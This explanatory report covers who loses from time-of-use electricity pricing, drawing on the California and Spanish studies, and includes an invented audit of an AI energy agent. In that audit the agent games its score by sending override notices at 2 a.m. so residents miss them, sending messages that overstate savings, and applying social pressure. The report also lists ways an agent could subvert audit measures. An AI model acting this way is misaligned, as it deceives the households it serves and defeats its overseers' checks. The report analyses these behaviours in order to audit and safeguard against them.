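The retired couple moves 20 kilowatt-hours of laundry and cooking to cheaper hours and does without 10 kilowatt-hours of cooling. The working couple only starts the dishwasher later, which moves 10 kilowatt-hours. The retired couple makes the bigger effort and still pays more.

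The $13 understates that couple's loss because it leaves out the warmer room and the trouble of rearranging the day. But the couple could have kept its old habits for $22.50, so by its own judgment the loss is between the two figures. The structural effect is therefore an upper limit on the harm, provided people understand the price. California law uses it this way. Before making time-of-use prices the default, the state's regulator must consider the hardship they would cause in hot inland areas if customers there didn't change their peak use at all, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Public Utilities Code*.

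With real households, comparing bills before and after the change can't separate the two effects, because a teenager may have left for college or the summer may have been hotter. George, Bell and colleagues (2017), in *California Statewide Opt-in Time-of-Use Pricing Pilot Interim Evaluation*, solved this with a control group and three calculated bills:

1. The old price applied to the control group's use.
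2. The new price applied to the control group's use.
3. The new price applied to the use of the households that faced it.

structural effect = bill 2 − bill 1

behavioral effect = bill 3 − bill 2

The evaluators used the control group's electricity consumption that summer to estimate what the other households would have consumed under the old prices. They also subtracted any difference between the groups that existed before the prices changed.

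### The California pilots

California's regulator, the CPUC, decided in 2015 to make time-of-use prices the default in 2019 if it could first make the findings that state law required. Section 745 of the state's utilities code forbids time-of-use prices that cause "unreasonable hardship" for seniors or economically vulnerable customers in hot climate zones, according to Counsel Stack's *Public Utilities Code*. The pilots were meant to show whether the prices would cause such hardship.

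More than 50,000 households served by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), Southern California Edison or San Diego Gas & Electric took part. The utilities paid people to join, told them little about the prices, and then randomly assigned them to a time-of-use plan or the standard price. George and colleagues expected the payment to attract people who would never have chosen a time-of-use plan but would make up much of its membership if customers were enrolled by default.

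The evaluators defined the groups before the pilots began. They divided each utility's area into hot, moderate and cool regions, and separated customers on CARE or FERA, two programs that discount electricity for lower-income households. In the hot regions of PG&E and Edison, they recruited extra seniors and extra households below the federal poverty line for one plan each, so these groups would be large enough to study separately. Choosing the groups in advance also kept anyone from searching the results for a group that supported a favored conclusion.

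In the first summer, average bills at PG&E and Edison rose for every group on every plan, by about $5 to $40 a month. Most groups offset only a small part of the structural increase. Poor households in PG&E's hot region didn't reduce their peak use, although those in Edison's hot region reduced theirs about as much as their neighbors did. Some households may have had nothing left to cut, but others didn't know when the peak hours were. On some plans, 30 to 40% of low-income customers couldn't name a single one.

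Over the full year, most of the increase disappeared, because the plans were cheaper than the standard price in winter. George, Bell and colleagues (2017), in *California Statewide Opt-in Time-of-Use Pricing Pilot Second Interim Evaluation*, report these changes in annual bills:

| Utility | Average customer | Largest increase | Largest decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| PG&E | $0 to −$6 | +$40, customers without discounts, hot region | −$36, low-income customers, moderate region |
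| Edison | $0 to −$10 | +$64, customers without discounts, hot region | −$47, customers without discounts, cool region |
| San Diego | Up to −$10 | +$20, all customers, hot region | −$28, customers without discounts, cool region |

In dollars, climate mattered more than income. But low-income customers have smaller bills to begin with, and at Edison their bills in most cases rose by a larger percentage than other customers' did.

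### Measuring hardship

The evaluators surveyed everyone in the pilots, including the control group, because a bill can't show whether a family skipped meals to pay it. About 82% completed the first survey. To measure economic hardship, George and colleagues looked for questions whose answers were correlated and combined four measures into one index: worry about paying bills, how often people had trouble paying them, a federal score of financial well-being, and the number of sources other than current income that people used to pay bills, such as loans from friends.

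The first health measure was simpler. It counted how often people had sought medical attention because their home was too hot, and the evaluators compared it only among customers who needed air conditioning for a medical condition. The second survey added excessive cold and a short index of general health. These are the groups that did significantly worse on the new prices than the control group:

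| | Economic hardship | Health |
|---|---|---|
| First summer | Edison: low-income customers on one plan, and households with incomes of one to two times the poverty line on another | Edison: about 10% more low-income customers on two plans sought care because of heat |
| December 2016 onward | PG&E: low-income customers in the hot region on one plan. San Diego: low-income customers in the moderate region on one plan | Edison: about 6% more low-income customers with electric heating on one plan sought care because of cold. San Diego: about 5% more low-income customers with air conditioning in the moderate region sought care because of heat, and one plan's group had a worse health index |

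The economic differences were equivalent, on average, to having trouble with about one more bill. Because this is an average, it could mean that everyone had trouble with one more bill, or that a sixth of the group had trouble with six more.

Some of these results may be due to chance. If an evaluator makes 20 independent comparisons and the prices harm nobody, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level. The groups also changed between the surveys, and an increase in heat illness is odd in a period that began in December. On the other hand, every group in the table had low or fairly low incomes, and none consisted of seniors. Much of the evaluators' testing was of low-income customers, so this pattern isn't conclusive, but it is a good reason for caution.

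The pilot results may also understate hardship. The utilities paid part of the incentive for joining as bill credits during the summer, and George and colleagues note that these credits largely or completely offset some of the increases. A family that got through August with such a credit might not have managed without it.

### Whom the regulator kept out

In 2017 the CPUC told the utilities to leave low-income customers in hot zones out of their next trial, which tested default enrollment. It made no such exception for seniors. When PG&E later moved most of its customers to time-of-use prices, it again left out people in hot zones who qualified for CARE or FERA, and people in its medical program, according to SJVCEO's *Continuing through Time of Use*. These customers could still choose the new prices. The law also requires affirmative consent from some other customers, such as those a utility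 may not disconnect without first visiting them.

The evidence for leaving out low-income customers was mixed, and the regulator could reasonably have included them. TURN, a consumer group, argued that the pilots had shown significant annual and summer bill impacts for all customers, especially low-income customers in hot zones. George and colleagues emphasized that the average annual change was close to zero. Both descriptions fit the data. Choosing between them depends on whether one judges the prices by the average customer's annual bill or by a low-income household's summer bills.

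### How averages hide harm

The two invented couples' bills rise by an average of $1.50 a month, but one couple pays $13 more and the other pays $10 less. A utility that published only the average would seem to have changed almost nothing. The average is accurate, and the utility needs it to know whether it will collect enough money, but it doesn't show whose bills rise.

Averaging bills over a year can hide harm in the same way. Many California customers paid $20 to $35 more a month in summer. A household that pays $25 more in each of four summer months and $12.50 less in each of the other eight has the same annual bill as before. The change is a nuisance for a household with savings, but one without savings may have to find an extra $100 by September, before the lower winter bills arrive.

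Dividing customers into groups helps, but the average for a group such as low-income customers in the hot region can still hide differences within it. George and colleagues therefore calculated what share of customers fell into each $10 range of bill increases. They also counted changes of less than $3 a month as neutral, so that trivial gains wouldn't make a plan look popular. For an audit, the share of a group that loses more than a stated amount is usually more informative than the group's average.

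### Why small groups defeat statistical tests

A test is more likely to miss real harm in a smaller group. Suppose 5% of medically vulnerable households would seek care for heat in an ordinary summer, and a new price raises this to 8%. With 200 households on the new price and 200 in the control group, the typical error in the difference is about 2.5 percentage points. A real increase of 3 points would reach statistical significance only about a quarter of the time. The evaluator would need more than 1,000 households in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it.

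If the study of 400 households measured an increase of exactly 3 points, its 95% range would run from a decrease of about 2 points to an increase of about 8. "No significant difference" correctly describes that result, but a regulator who reads it as "no harm" has made a serious mistake, because the study can't rule out that the price more than doubled the rate. The evaluator should state in advance the smallest increase that would matter, then report whether the study can rule it out.

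Large studies have the opposite problem. George and colleagues warn that with so many respondents, even trivial differences in survey scores can be statistically significant.

Groups also shrink during a study. After a year, a third of the low-income customers on one plan in Edison's hot region had moved, become ineligible or dropped out of the pilot. To avoid bias, the evaluators still included the customers who dropped out when they analyzed electricity use.

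### Elderly, disabled and minority households

Groups that nobody listed in advance can be harmed too. White and Sintov (2020), in *Health and financial impacts of demand-side response measures differ across sociodemographic groups*, looked beyond income and age when they analyzed 7,487 households in a randomized time-of-use pricing pilot in the southwestern United States. Assignment to time-of-use prices raised bills more for households with elderly or disabled members than for others. Health outcomes were worse for households with disabled or ethnic minority members than for less vulnerable households.

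In the main California test, George and colleagues asked whether a group on the new prices did worse than the same group on the old ones. White and Sintov instead asked whether the prices affected one group more than another. The results for older people are therefore compatible. A retired couple with savings, for example, could see their bills rise by more than other people's without suffering the kind of hardship that California's index measures.

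Minority households had worse health outcomes, but White and Sintov don't list them among those with disproportionate bill increases. This may be because some of these households kept their bills down by using less cooling. An audit of costs alone would then count them as successes. Ohio State's *Demand-based billing disproportionately increases costs, compromises health for some users* describes a related problem, in which poor households have to choose between paying for electricity and buying food or medicine.

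Random assignment makes it fairly safe to attribute changes within each group to the prices, but it doesn't show why the groups differ, because disability and living in a badly insulated apartment weren't randomly assigned. If poor insulation is the cause, exempting disabled customers would miss many of the people at risk. White and Sintov conclude only that designers of electricity prices should consider vulnerable groups separately and test which designs avoid harming them.

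### Real-time prices in Spain

An auditor often doesn't know who belongs to which group. In 2015 Spain made real-time prices the default for households. Researchers later obtained hourly meter readings for 1.3 million homes, but they knew only the mix of incomes in each zip code, not the income of any household.

To estimate household incomes, Reguant, Fabra and Wang (2025), in *The Distributional Impacts of Time-Varying Electricity Pricing*, sorted the homes in each province into up to 12 types, based on whether a home had electric heating, when it used electricity, and its contracted power, the maximum it may draw at any moment. They then looked for the mix of incomes in each type that would best reproduce the known mix in every zip code. It would be simpler to assume that every home has its zip code's mix of incomes, but this fails if rich and poor people live near each other and use electricity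 differently.

An invented case with two types shows how this works. In one zip code, 80% of homes have high contracted power and 52% of households are rich. In another, 30% have high contracted power and 27% are rich. If h is the share of high-power homes that are rich and l is the share of low-power homes that are rich, then:

0.8h + 0.2l = 0.52

0.3h + 0.7l = 0.27

The solution is h = 62% and l = 12%. The simple approach would have given every home in the first zip code a 52% chance of being rich, whatever its contracted power. The calculation assumes that a high-power home is equally likely to be rich in both zip codes. Reguant and colleagues relax this assumption in their main version by also using each home's own consumption and contracted power.

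They calculated each home's bill under a flat price, real-time prices, and the time-of-use charges that Spain made compulsory in 2021, setting all three to raise the same revenue:

| Compared with a flat price | Poorest fifth | Richest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time prices: average change per month | About €0 | About €0 |
| Real-time prices: share who pay more | 37% | 37% |
| Time-of-use charges: average change per month | −€0.60 | +€0.90 |
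| Time-of-use charges: share who pay more | 39% | 54% |

The time-of-use charges favor poorer households, which use a smaller share of their electricity at peak hours. This effect almost disappears with the simple approach. Even the better method may understate it, because a national spending survey shows a steeper link between income and contracted power than the method finds. Households in the poorest fifth gain on average, but 39% of them lose.

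The calculation holds everyone's use fixed, so it measures only structural effects. For real-time prices, these are probably close to the whole effect. *Estimating the Elasticity to Real-Time Pricing* (Fabra, Rapson and colleagues, 2021) found no difference in behavior between Spanish households that faced these prices and those that didn't.

*The Distributional Impacts of Real-Time Pricing* (Cahana, Fabra and colleagues, 2022) found real-time prices regressive, meaning that they hurt poorer households more. The 2025 version of the study finds them almost neutral because two effects cancel. Price changes within a month favor poorer households, who use less at expensive hours, but changes between months hurt them because they rely more on electric heating in winter, when power cost more. A modest change in either effect could therefore reverse the result. Reguant and colleagues also warn that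 they may have underestimated the harm to poorer households because the data lack December.

Bills also vary more from month to month under real-time prices. For the poorest fifth, the typical swing rises from 33% to 36% of the average bill, or from about €16 to €17 on a bill of €48. It rises more for the richest fifth, from 25% to 30%, but those households can absorb it more easily. Time-of-use charges reduce the swing for both groups.

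An AI company that knows where its users live but not what they earn could make the same mistake as the simple approach, and find no harm because it compared neighborhoods instead of individual users. Inferring each user's income would improve the audit. But the company should keep the inferred incomes away from the system it is auditing, which could otherwise use them to decide whom to pressure.

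### Households that can't join

People can also lose by being left out of a program. Ontario's thermostat program is open only to homes with central air conditioning and an internet-connected thermostat, and the Canadian automation trial accepted mostly homeowners. A tenant may not be allowed to replace a thermostat or install a car charger, and may move before the equipment pays for itself.

Customers who can't join a program may still pay for it. Suppose a utility with 100,000 customers pays 10,000 of them $50 a year each for control of their thermostats. It recovers the $500,000 by adding $5 a year to every customer's bill. If the program avoids $300,000 of other costs, that takes $3 back off each bill, so members gain $48 a year and everyone else loses $2. If it avoids $800,000, members gain $53 and everyone else gains $3. Customers excluded from the payments therefore aren't necessarily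 worse off, but they are if the program costs more than it saves, as Ontario's did in 2024.

Some recent projects supply the equipment. In June 2026 Sonoma Clean Power, a public utility in northern California, said it hoped to install smart thermostats in up to 1,000 income-qualified homes at no upfront cost. It is using $5 million in state funding and working with community groups to enroll more lower-income customers (Martucci, 2026, *Sonoma Clean Power aims for 1,000 no-cost smart thermostats amid VPP push*). *Assessing thermal comfort and participation in residential demand flexibility programs* (Nambiar, Schiavon and colleagues, 2025) studied three homes, one of them rented, in the remote town of Cordova, Alaska, after the project had installed controllable heat pumps in them.

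Some households are less able than others to use free equipment. Nambiar and colleagues cite earlier field studies in which larger households, and those with dependents or pets, were less flexible. A family with a newborn may have the same thermostat as the couple next door but be much less willing to let the temperature change. If the program pays by the kilowatt-hour, the family will earn less from it.

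### Remedies and what they miss

California promised bill protection to customers it moved to new prices by default. For the first year, the utility compares what a customer paid with what the old price would have cost, and refunds any excess. Suppose a household pays $25 more in each of four summer months and $10 less in each of the other eight. It gets back the $20 it overpaid for the year, but it had to find an extra $100 during the summer. Protection also weakens the incentive to use less at the peak, because a household that expects a refund ultimately pays only the old price for an extra kilowatt-hour.

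Many people didn't understand the protection. When Edison and San Diego described it to customers and asked whether they understood, over 86% said yes. PG&E gave its customers the same description and asked them to pick the correct meaning from four options, and only 28 to 59% did, depending on the group. Some expected a credit every month, and a family that makes this mistake may spend money it will need for the next bill.

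Balanced payment plans, which charge the same amount every month and settle the difference later, spread out high summer bills but don't reduce a higher annual cost. They may also make people less attentive to the price. George and colleagues suggest changing the prices themselves. San Diego's standard price was already higher in summer, so moving to time-of-use prices barely changed seasonal bills there, even though its peak prices stood out more than those of some plans at the other utilities. Much of the jump in summer bills at PG&E and Edison therefore came from introducing seasonal prices at the same time as time-of-day prices.

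Exemptions protect people from the worst case without requiring them to do anything, but they leave some people on a price that costs them more. Few of those people are likely to switch, given how rarely households in Sacramento left whatever plan they were on. An exemption based on income requires the utility to know who qualifies. Of about 25,600 people in the California survey who seemed eligible for CARE or FERA, 27% weren't receiving the discount.

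Discounts reduce the harm in proportion to the bill. A 30% discount would cut the retired couple's $13 increase to $9.10, but the couple would still be at home during the expensive hours. A fixed credit would fit the problem better. If the utility paid the couple $22.50 a month, based on its use in the year before the new price, the couple could keep its old habits and be no worse off. The couple would also still save the full 45 cents for each kilowatt-hour it didn't use at the peak. The obvious source of funding for the credit is households like the working couple, whose bills fell by $7.50 before they had changed anything.

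## Auditing an AI energy agent, step by step

A utility can use a credit to make up for a harmful price because everyone knows what the price is. An AI agent may treat each of 10,000 homes differently, so an auditor has to work out from experiments what it did to them. The agent in this example and all the figures from its audit are invented.

### The agent and the rules for judging it

An energy company runs the agent in 10,000 homes whose residents joined voluntarily. The agent can raise a thermostat by up to 2°C during an event, write messages, and pay $1 for each kilowatt-hour a home saves against its baseline. It earns one point for each kilowatt-hour it cuts during events and loses two points for each override. The sign-up terms include the 2°C limit and a guarantee that residents can always override the agent, so their consent covers any adjustment they learn of in time to object.

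The company randomly divides the homes into five groups of 2,000. One group gets no steering, three get one lever each, and the last gets all three levers. The agent learns during June. The company then freezes it for 16 events between July and mid-September, so that the trial measures a single policy.

Before seeing any results, the company writes down four conditions for keeping a lever:

1. At least half of the people it affects know about it at the time.
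2. It doesn't depend on false beliefs.
3. Households that understand it value it, on average, at zero dollars or more.
4. The trial can rule out a rise of more than 2 percentage points in the share of medically vulnerable homes where someone seeks care because of heat. If only this condition fails, the company can keep using the lever in other homes.

These thresholds are value judgments, and another company could reasonably set stricter ones.

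The scoring formula gives the agent an incentive to prevent overrides, and it appears from the logs to have found a way. In early June it sent notices at noon, and people overrode 12% of adjustments. By July it was sending them at 2 a.m., and the rate had fallen to 5%. Overrides may have fallen because people didn't see the notices. The agent may also have learned which homes were empty in the afternoon and made its larger adjustments there.

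### What the trial finds

| Per home | Thermostat | Messages | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut during an event, kWh | 1.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Extra use for precooling, kWh | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Snapback and use moved to later, kWh | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Net cut, kWh | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Persistence after the agent stops | None detected | 70% | 10% |
| Refusals | 5% of adjustments | 2% of homes | 1% of homes |
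| Knew about it | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| Value for the summer, homes without steering | +$1 | −$1 | +$9 |
| Value for the summer, homes with the lever | +$1 | +$2 | +$9 |
| Vulnerable homes seeking care for heat (5% without steering) | 6% | 5% | 9% |

**Effect.** Homes without steering use 6.0 kilowatt-hours during an event, and homes with thermostat control use 4.2. With groups this large, each estimated cut could be off by about 0.16 kilowatt-hours, so the messages do have an effect, but its size is uncertain. The paid homes save 0.6 kilowatt-hours per event, but the company's baseline overstates this as 1.0, so each kilowatt-hour actually saved costs $1.67.

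The group with all three levers cuts its use by 2.3 kilowatt-hours, less than the 2.7 expected from adding the separate effects, because adjusting the thermostat saves less when a family has already turned off its air conditioner for money. The override rate in this group is only 3%. The agent has started messaging households just before events to say how many of their neighbors are taking part. A lever that is acceptable alone may therefore be unacceptable when combined with the others.

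**Persistence.** In mid-September the company turns off the agent for a random half of each steered group and compares homes on the next four hot afternoons. Homes that had received messages still save 0.21 kilowatt-hours, 70% of their earlier 0.30. But the true saving could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.40, so the 70% is very uncertain.

**Awareness.** The day after an event, 32% of the thermostat homes say there was one, as do 15% of the homes without steering, which had no event. After correcting for such false reports, the share of thermostat homes that knew is (32 − 15) ÷ (100 − 15) = 20%. If only homes that knew could override, the 5% override rate means that a quarter of them did.

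**Willingness to pay.** In September the company offers choices with real money at stake, as Allcott and Kessler did for home energy reports. It first describes each lever accurately to the homes that were not steered. These homes would pay $1 to avoid the messages, while homes that received them would pay $2 to keep them. The recipients believe the messages saved them $25 over the summer, but the true figure is 64 cents, at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The messages had often quoted a full year's savings from much larger changes. After the company tells a random half of the recipients the true figure, that half would pay $1 to avoid the messages.

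**Harm by group.** Each group includes 160 homes with a medically vulnerable member. Someone sought care because of heat in 14 of these homes in the payment group and 8 in the group without steering. Some people may have endured the heat to earn the payment, or the difference may be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from a fall of 2 percentage points to a rise of 9. The results for the other two levers are nearly as imprecise. The company would need about 1,900 vulnerable homes in each group to have a good chance of ruling out a 2-point rise, but it has 800 in total.

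### How to interpret each test

| Test | Result expected from legitimate steering | Result expected from manipulation | What stays ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score and logs | The agent gains when people accept a good reason | It gains when people don't notice or are misinformed | An incentive that it may never have acted on |
| Effect during events | A cut of any size | A cut of any size | How the agent achieved it |
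| Precooling and snapback | Extra use that the company counts and discloses | Extra use that inflates the credited savings | A large snapback after a cut that the grid needed |
| Persistence | People keep a change they can explain, or stop when the payments do | The change lasts because nobody noticed it | A lasting change in what people like |
| Overrides and awareness | Most people know, and few refuse | Few know, and many of those refuse | Few know, and few of those refuse |
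| Willingness to pay | People who understand the lever value it before and after | Approval disappears when people learn the facts | Approval that grows with honest experience |
| Fact-check of messages | Claims are true and relevant | False claims raise the score | True claims that leave out the drawbacks |
| Harm by group | The trial rules out serious harm | The agent gains most from people who can least afford to refuse | No significant difference in a small group |

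### A verdict for each lever

The thermostat adjustments fail the audit because only 20% of people know about them in time to refuse. The company could go back to sending notices at noon and repeat the trial, accepting that more people will override the adjustments.

The messages also fail, because their effect on electricity use is small and people value them only while they believe in savings that don't exist. Accurate messages might pass, but the company would have to test them separately because they may save less electricity.

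The payments pass the audit in most homes because people know about them, can ignore them, and value them at $9 for the summer. But the company should exclude medically vulnerable homes until it can pool data with other companies for a large enough trial. It should also change how it calculates payments, because the bad baseline overpays households, though it doesn't mislead them.

The thermostat verdict would reverse if 83% of those homes, instead of 32%, had said in the survey that there was an event. Then 80% of people would have known about the event, and the same 5% override rate would mean that only about 6% of them refused. The meter readings and logs would be identical. But people would evidently have read the 2 a.m. notice in the morning, so the agent's choice of empty homes would be the better explanation for the drop in overrides. The lever would then pass, except in medically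 vulnerable homes.

### Where the comparison with utilities breaks down

A utility's tariffs are public, few and fixed between reviews, so neighbors can compare them and a regulator can read them before they take effect. If the company let the agent set the payments itself, there would be 10,000 tariffs, too many for a newspaper to print. The agent could learn that one family will sit in a warm room for $1 and another for 30 cents, and neither family would know what the other was getting.

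So far, personalized text is less alarming than personalized prices. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had language models discuss political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. Giving a model information about the person raised its persuasive effect by an average of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, while telling it to use facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. However, the models were given people's opinions and some demographic details, whereas an energy agent would also have data on how each home had responded to every earlier message.

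Letting people reply makes a larger difference. In the same experiments, a conversation with a model was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Trials of printed letters may therefore understate how persuasive an energy agent can be in a chat.

AI systems also persuade people better in text than skilled humans do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and researched them for about eight hours, but AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. The share of false claims had almost no relationship to whether people thought their partner had lied. An auditor therefore has to check the facts in an agent's messages rather than rely on recipients' trust.

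The effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points when the researchers asked again five to ten months later. An energy agent, though, can repeat its message every week.

An auditor also needs to measure behavior as well as opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that conversations lasting about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Telling the model to give facts about the issue worked well on opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. Both studies paid participants, so an energy agent may struggle to hold people's attention for seven minutes.

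Developers have started testing their models for manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3 Pro. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to guilt or false urgency, when testers told it to use such cues. The rate was 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive. An energy agent's situation is closer to the second case. At that rate, an agent sending two messages a week to each of 10,000 homes would send about 1,760 messages containing such a cue every week, though the rate may well be lower for messages about electricity than for conversations about politics.

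Counting cues isn't enough to judge harm. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in people's beliefs and behavior, and using more cues often made no detectable difference. The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, and results in India differed from those in the UK and the US, so an energy company can't rely on a test the developer ran in another field or country.

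An agent keeps changing, and this is the hardest difference to deal with. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. An evaluation of the August version would have been badly out of date seven months later, even though the model had the same name. An agent that learns from each event can change much faster, so a trial of last month's policy may not describe this month's.

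### When audit measures become targets

A company that dislikes the results of an audit may be tempted to put the audit's measures into the agent's score. Penalizing overrides can make things worse by rewarding the agent for sending notices when people are less likely to see them. At each event in the 2,000 thermostat homes, a noon notice leads to 240 overrides and a 2 a.m. notice to 100. If the difference arises because fewer people see the night notice, then at two points per override the agent gains 280 points by sending it at night. If the company raises the penalty to ten points to show that it takes refusals seriously, the agent gains 1,400.

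The agent could also lower the override rate by moving the override button into a menu, or by dropping the households that use it, as utilities already do. Or it could leave the thermostat alone in homes where someone is hot, which is what the company wanted. All of these raise the score, and an auditor can't tell them apart from the override rate alone.

Other measures have the same weakness. An agent scored on awareness could send a memorable notice on the morning of the survey and hide the rest. An agent scored on willingness to pay could exaggerate what it saves, which is how the invented messages gained approval.

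In the persuasion research, optimizing for a score damaged something the score left out. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which reply would persuade a person most, then used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. In open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, although nobody had asked for false claims. Explicitly telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product of choosing replies for persuasion.

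### Safeguards and their costs

A permanent randomized holdout is the most useful safeguard. The company randomly picks 5% of homes, including 5% of each year's new members, and never steers them. Their electricity use shows what people would do without the agent, even after it has changed everyone else's habits. With 500 homes in the holdout, the company gives up about 1,150 kilowatt-hours of savings per event, or 5% of the total. It should also pay those members something, since they joined expecting to benefit. A holdout of this size can reliably detect a cut of about 0.3 kilowatt-hours per home, which is enough to measure the effect of the thermostats well but barely enough for the messages.

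The company should also keep some measures out of training. A separate team would run the awareness surveys, priced choices and health checks, and neither the agent nor the people who tune it would see individual answers. The agent would improve more slowly, because it couldn't learn from complaints raised only through these measures, but ordinary complaints should still reach it.

Managers can undo this separation by trying versions until one passes. If ten bad versions each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. The company therefore needs to limit the number of attempts and publish the failures, which is embarrassing but inexpensive.

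Limits on what the agent can change protect people even when the measurements are wrong. The company could fix the notice time at noon, cap the temperature, publish a single payment rate and limit the length of messages. It would lose some savings, most obviously because a noon notice allows more overrides. The evidence that limits on text work is good. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, its advantage over debaters who had trained against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. It was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, so a length limit reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

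Finally, the company can stop updating the agent between audits. If each audit takes a summer, that means one update a year, which is probably too slow. As a compromise, the company can run the new version in 1,000 random homes for four weeks while another 1,000 keep the old one. That would catch a sudden drop in awareness but miss habits that take months to form.

### AI agents already managing household energy

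The main published evidence on a real system comes from car charging in Britain. *AI in Charge*, by Metcalfe, Schein and colleagues, studies a tariff under which AI decides when a customer's car charges, following wholesale prices. The researchers offered randomly chosen people money to join and followed them for more than a year. The trial covered more than 13,000 households (Middleton 2025, *AI-managed EV charging could dramatically cut energy bills*). The tariff cut household demand in peak hours by 42%, all of which moved to cheaper hours. Estimates that didn't use the randomization were different, which strengthens the case for a holdout.

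Drivers in that trial set how full the battery had to be and by when, and the agent worked within those limits, according to Evison (2025), in *AI-managed EV charging ‘could save £650’ on bills*. The £650 is the maximum saving. GB News reported that more than half of the households never overrode the AI and that 85% of those who took up the tariff kept it for the full 12 months. These figures are encouraging, and drivers who find their cars ready on time have little reason to object, but the figures don't show how many drivers knew what the system was doing on a given night. Centre for Net Zero (2025), the institute behind the research, describes itself as autonomous, but Octopus Energy Group, an energy supplier, founded it.

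Results from people who choose such a system may not extend to everyone else. Burlig, Bushnell and Rapson (2026), in *If You Build It, They May Not Come*, tested managed charging on all the electric cars in a California utility's area instead of on volunteers. Few owners enrolled when offered high payments, and the researchers could rule out even a modest effect on electricity use across everyone they had invited. Payments can shift charging while they last, but *Show Me the Money!* found that drivers went back to their old charging times when the payments stopped, and that moral appeals had no detectable effect.

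Language-model agents are newer in homes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, tested one on 233 students in Beijing dormitories. For five weeks, the agent wrote one group weekly messages with suggestions based on each student's electricity use and earlier replies. These students' rooms used 0.49 kilowatt-hours a day less than those of students who got a similar report without the suggestions. The advantage over plain text reports was clear by the second week and held steady.

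The experiment is small. The final electricity analysis covers only 169 students, who copied the readings from the university's system themselves, and a follow-up three months later relied on students' reports of their own habits. Running the agent cost about $8 per student and saved about $2 of electricity and hot water, though falling AI prices may have changed that. A researcher checked every suggestion for safety before it went out, which would be hard to do for 10,000 homes. Li and colleagues measured how satisfied students were, but not what they would have paid to keep or avoid the messages.

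Companies are giving these systems more of the home to control. In October 2026, the thermostat aggregator Renew Home renamed itself Everyday Electric and launched a "whole-home" virtual power plant, as Martucci (2026) reported in *Smart thermostat aggregator rebrands, launches ‘whole-home’ virtual power plant*. Chief executive Ben Brown said the virtual plant could reduce the need for new power plants and hold down costs for all customers.
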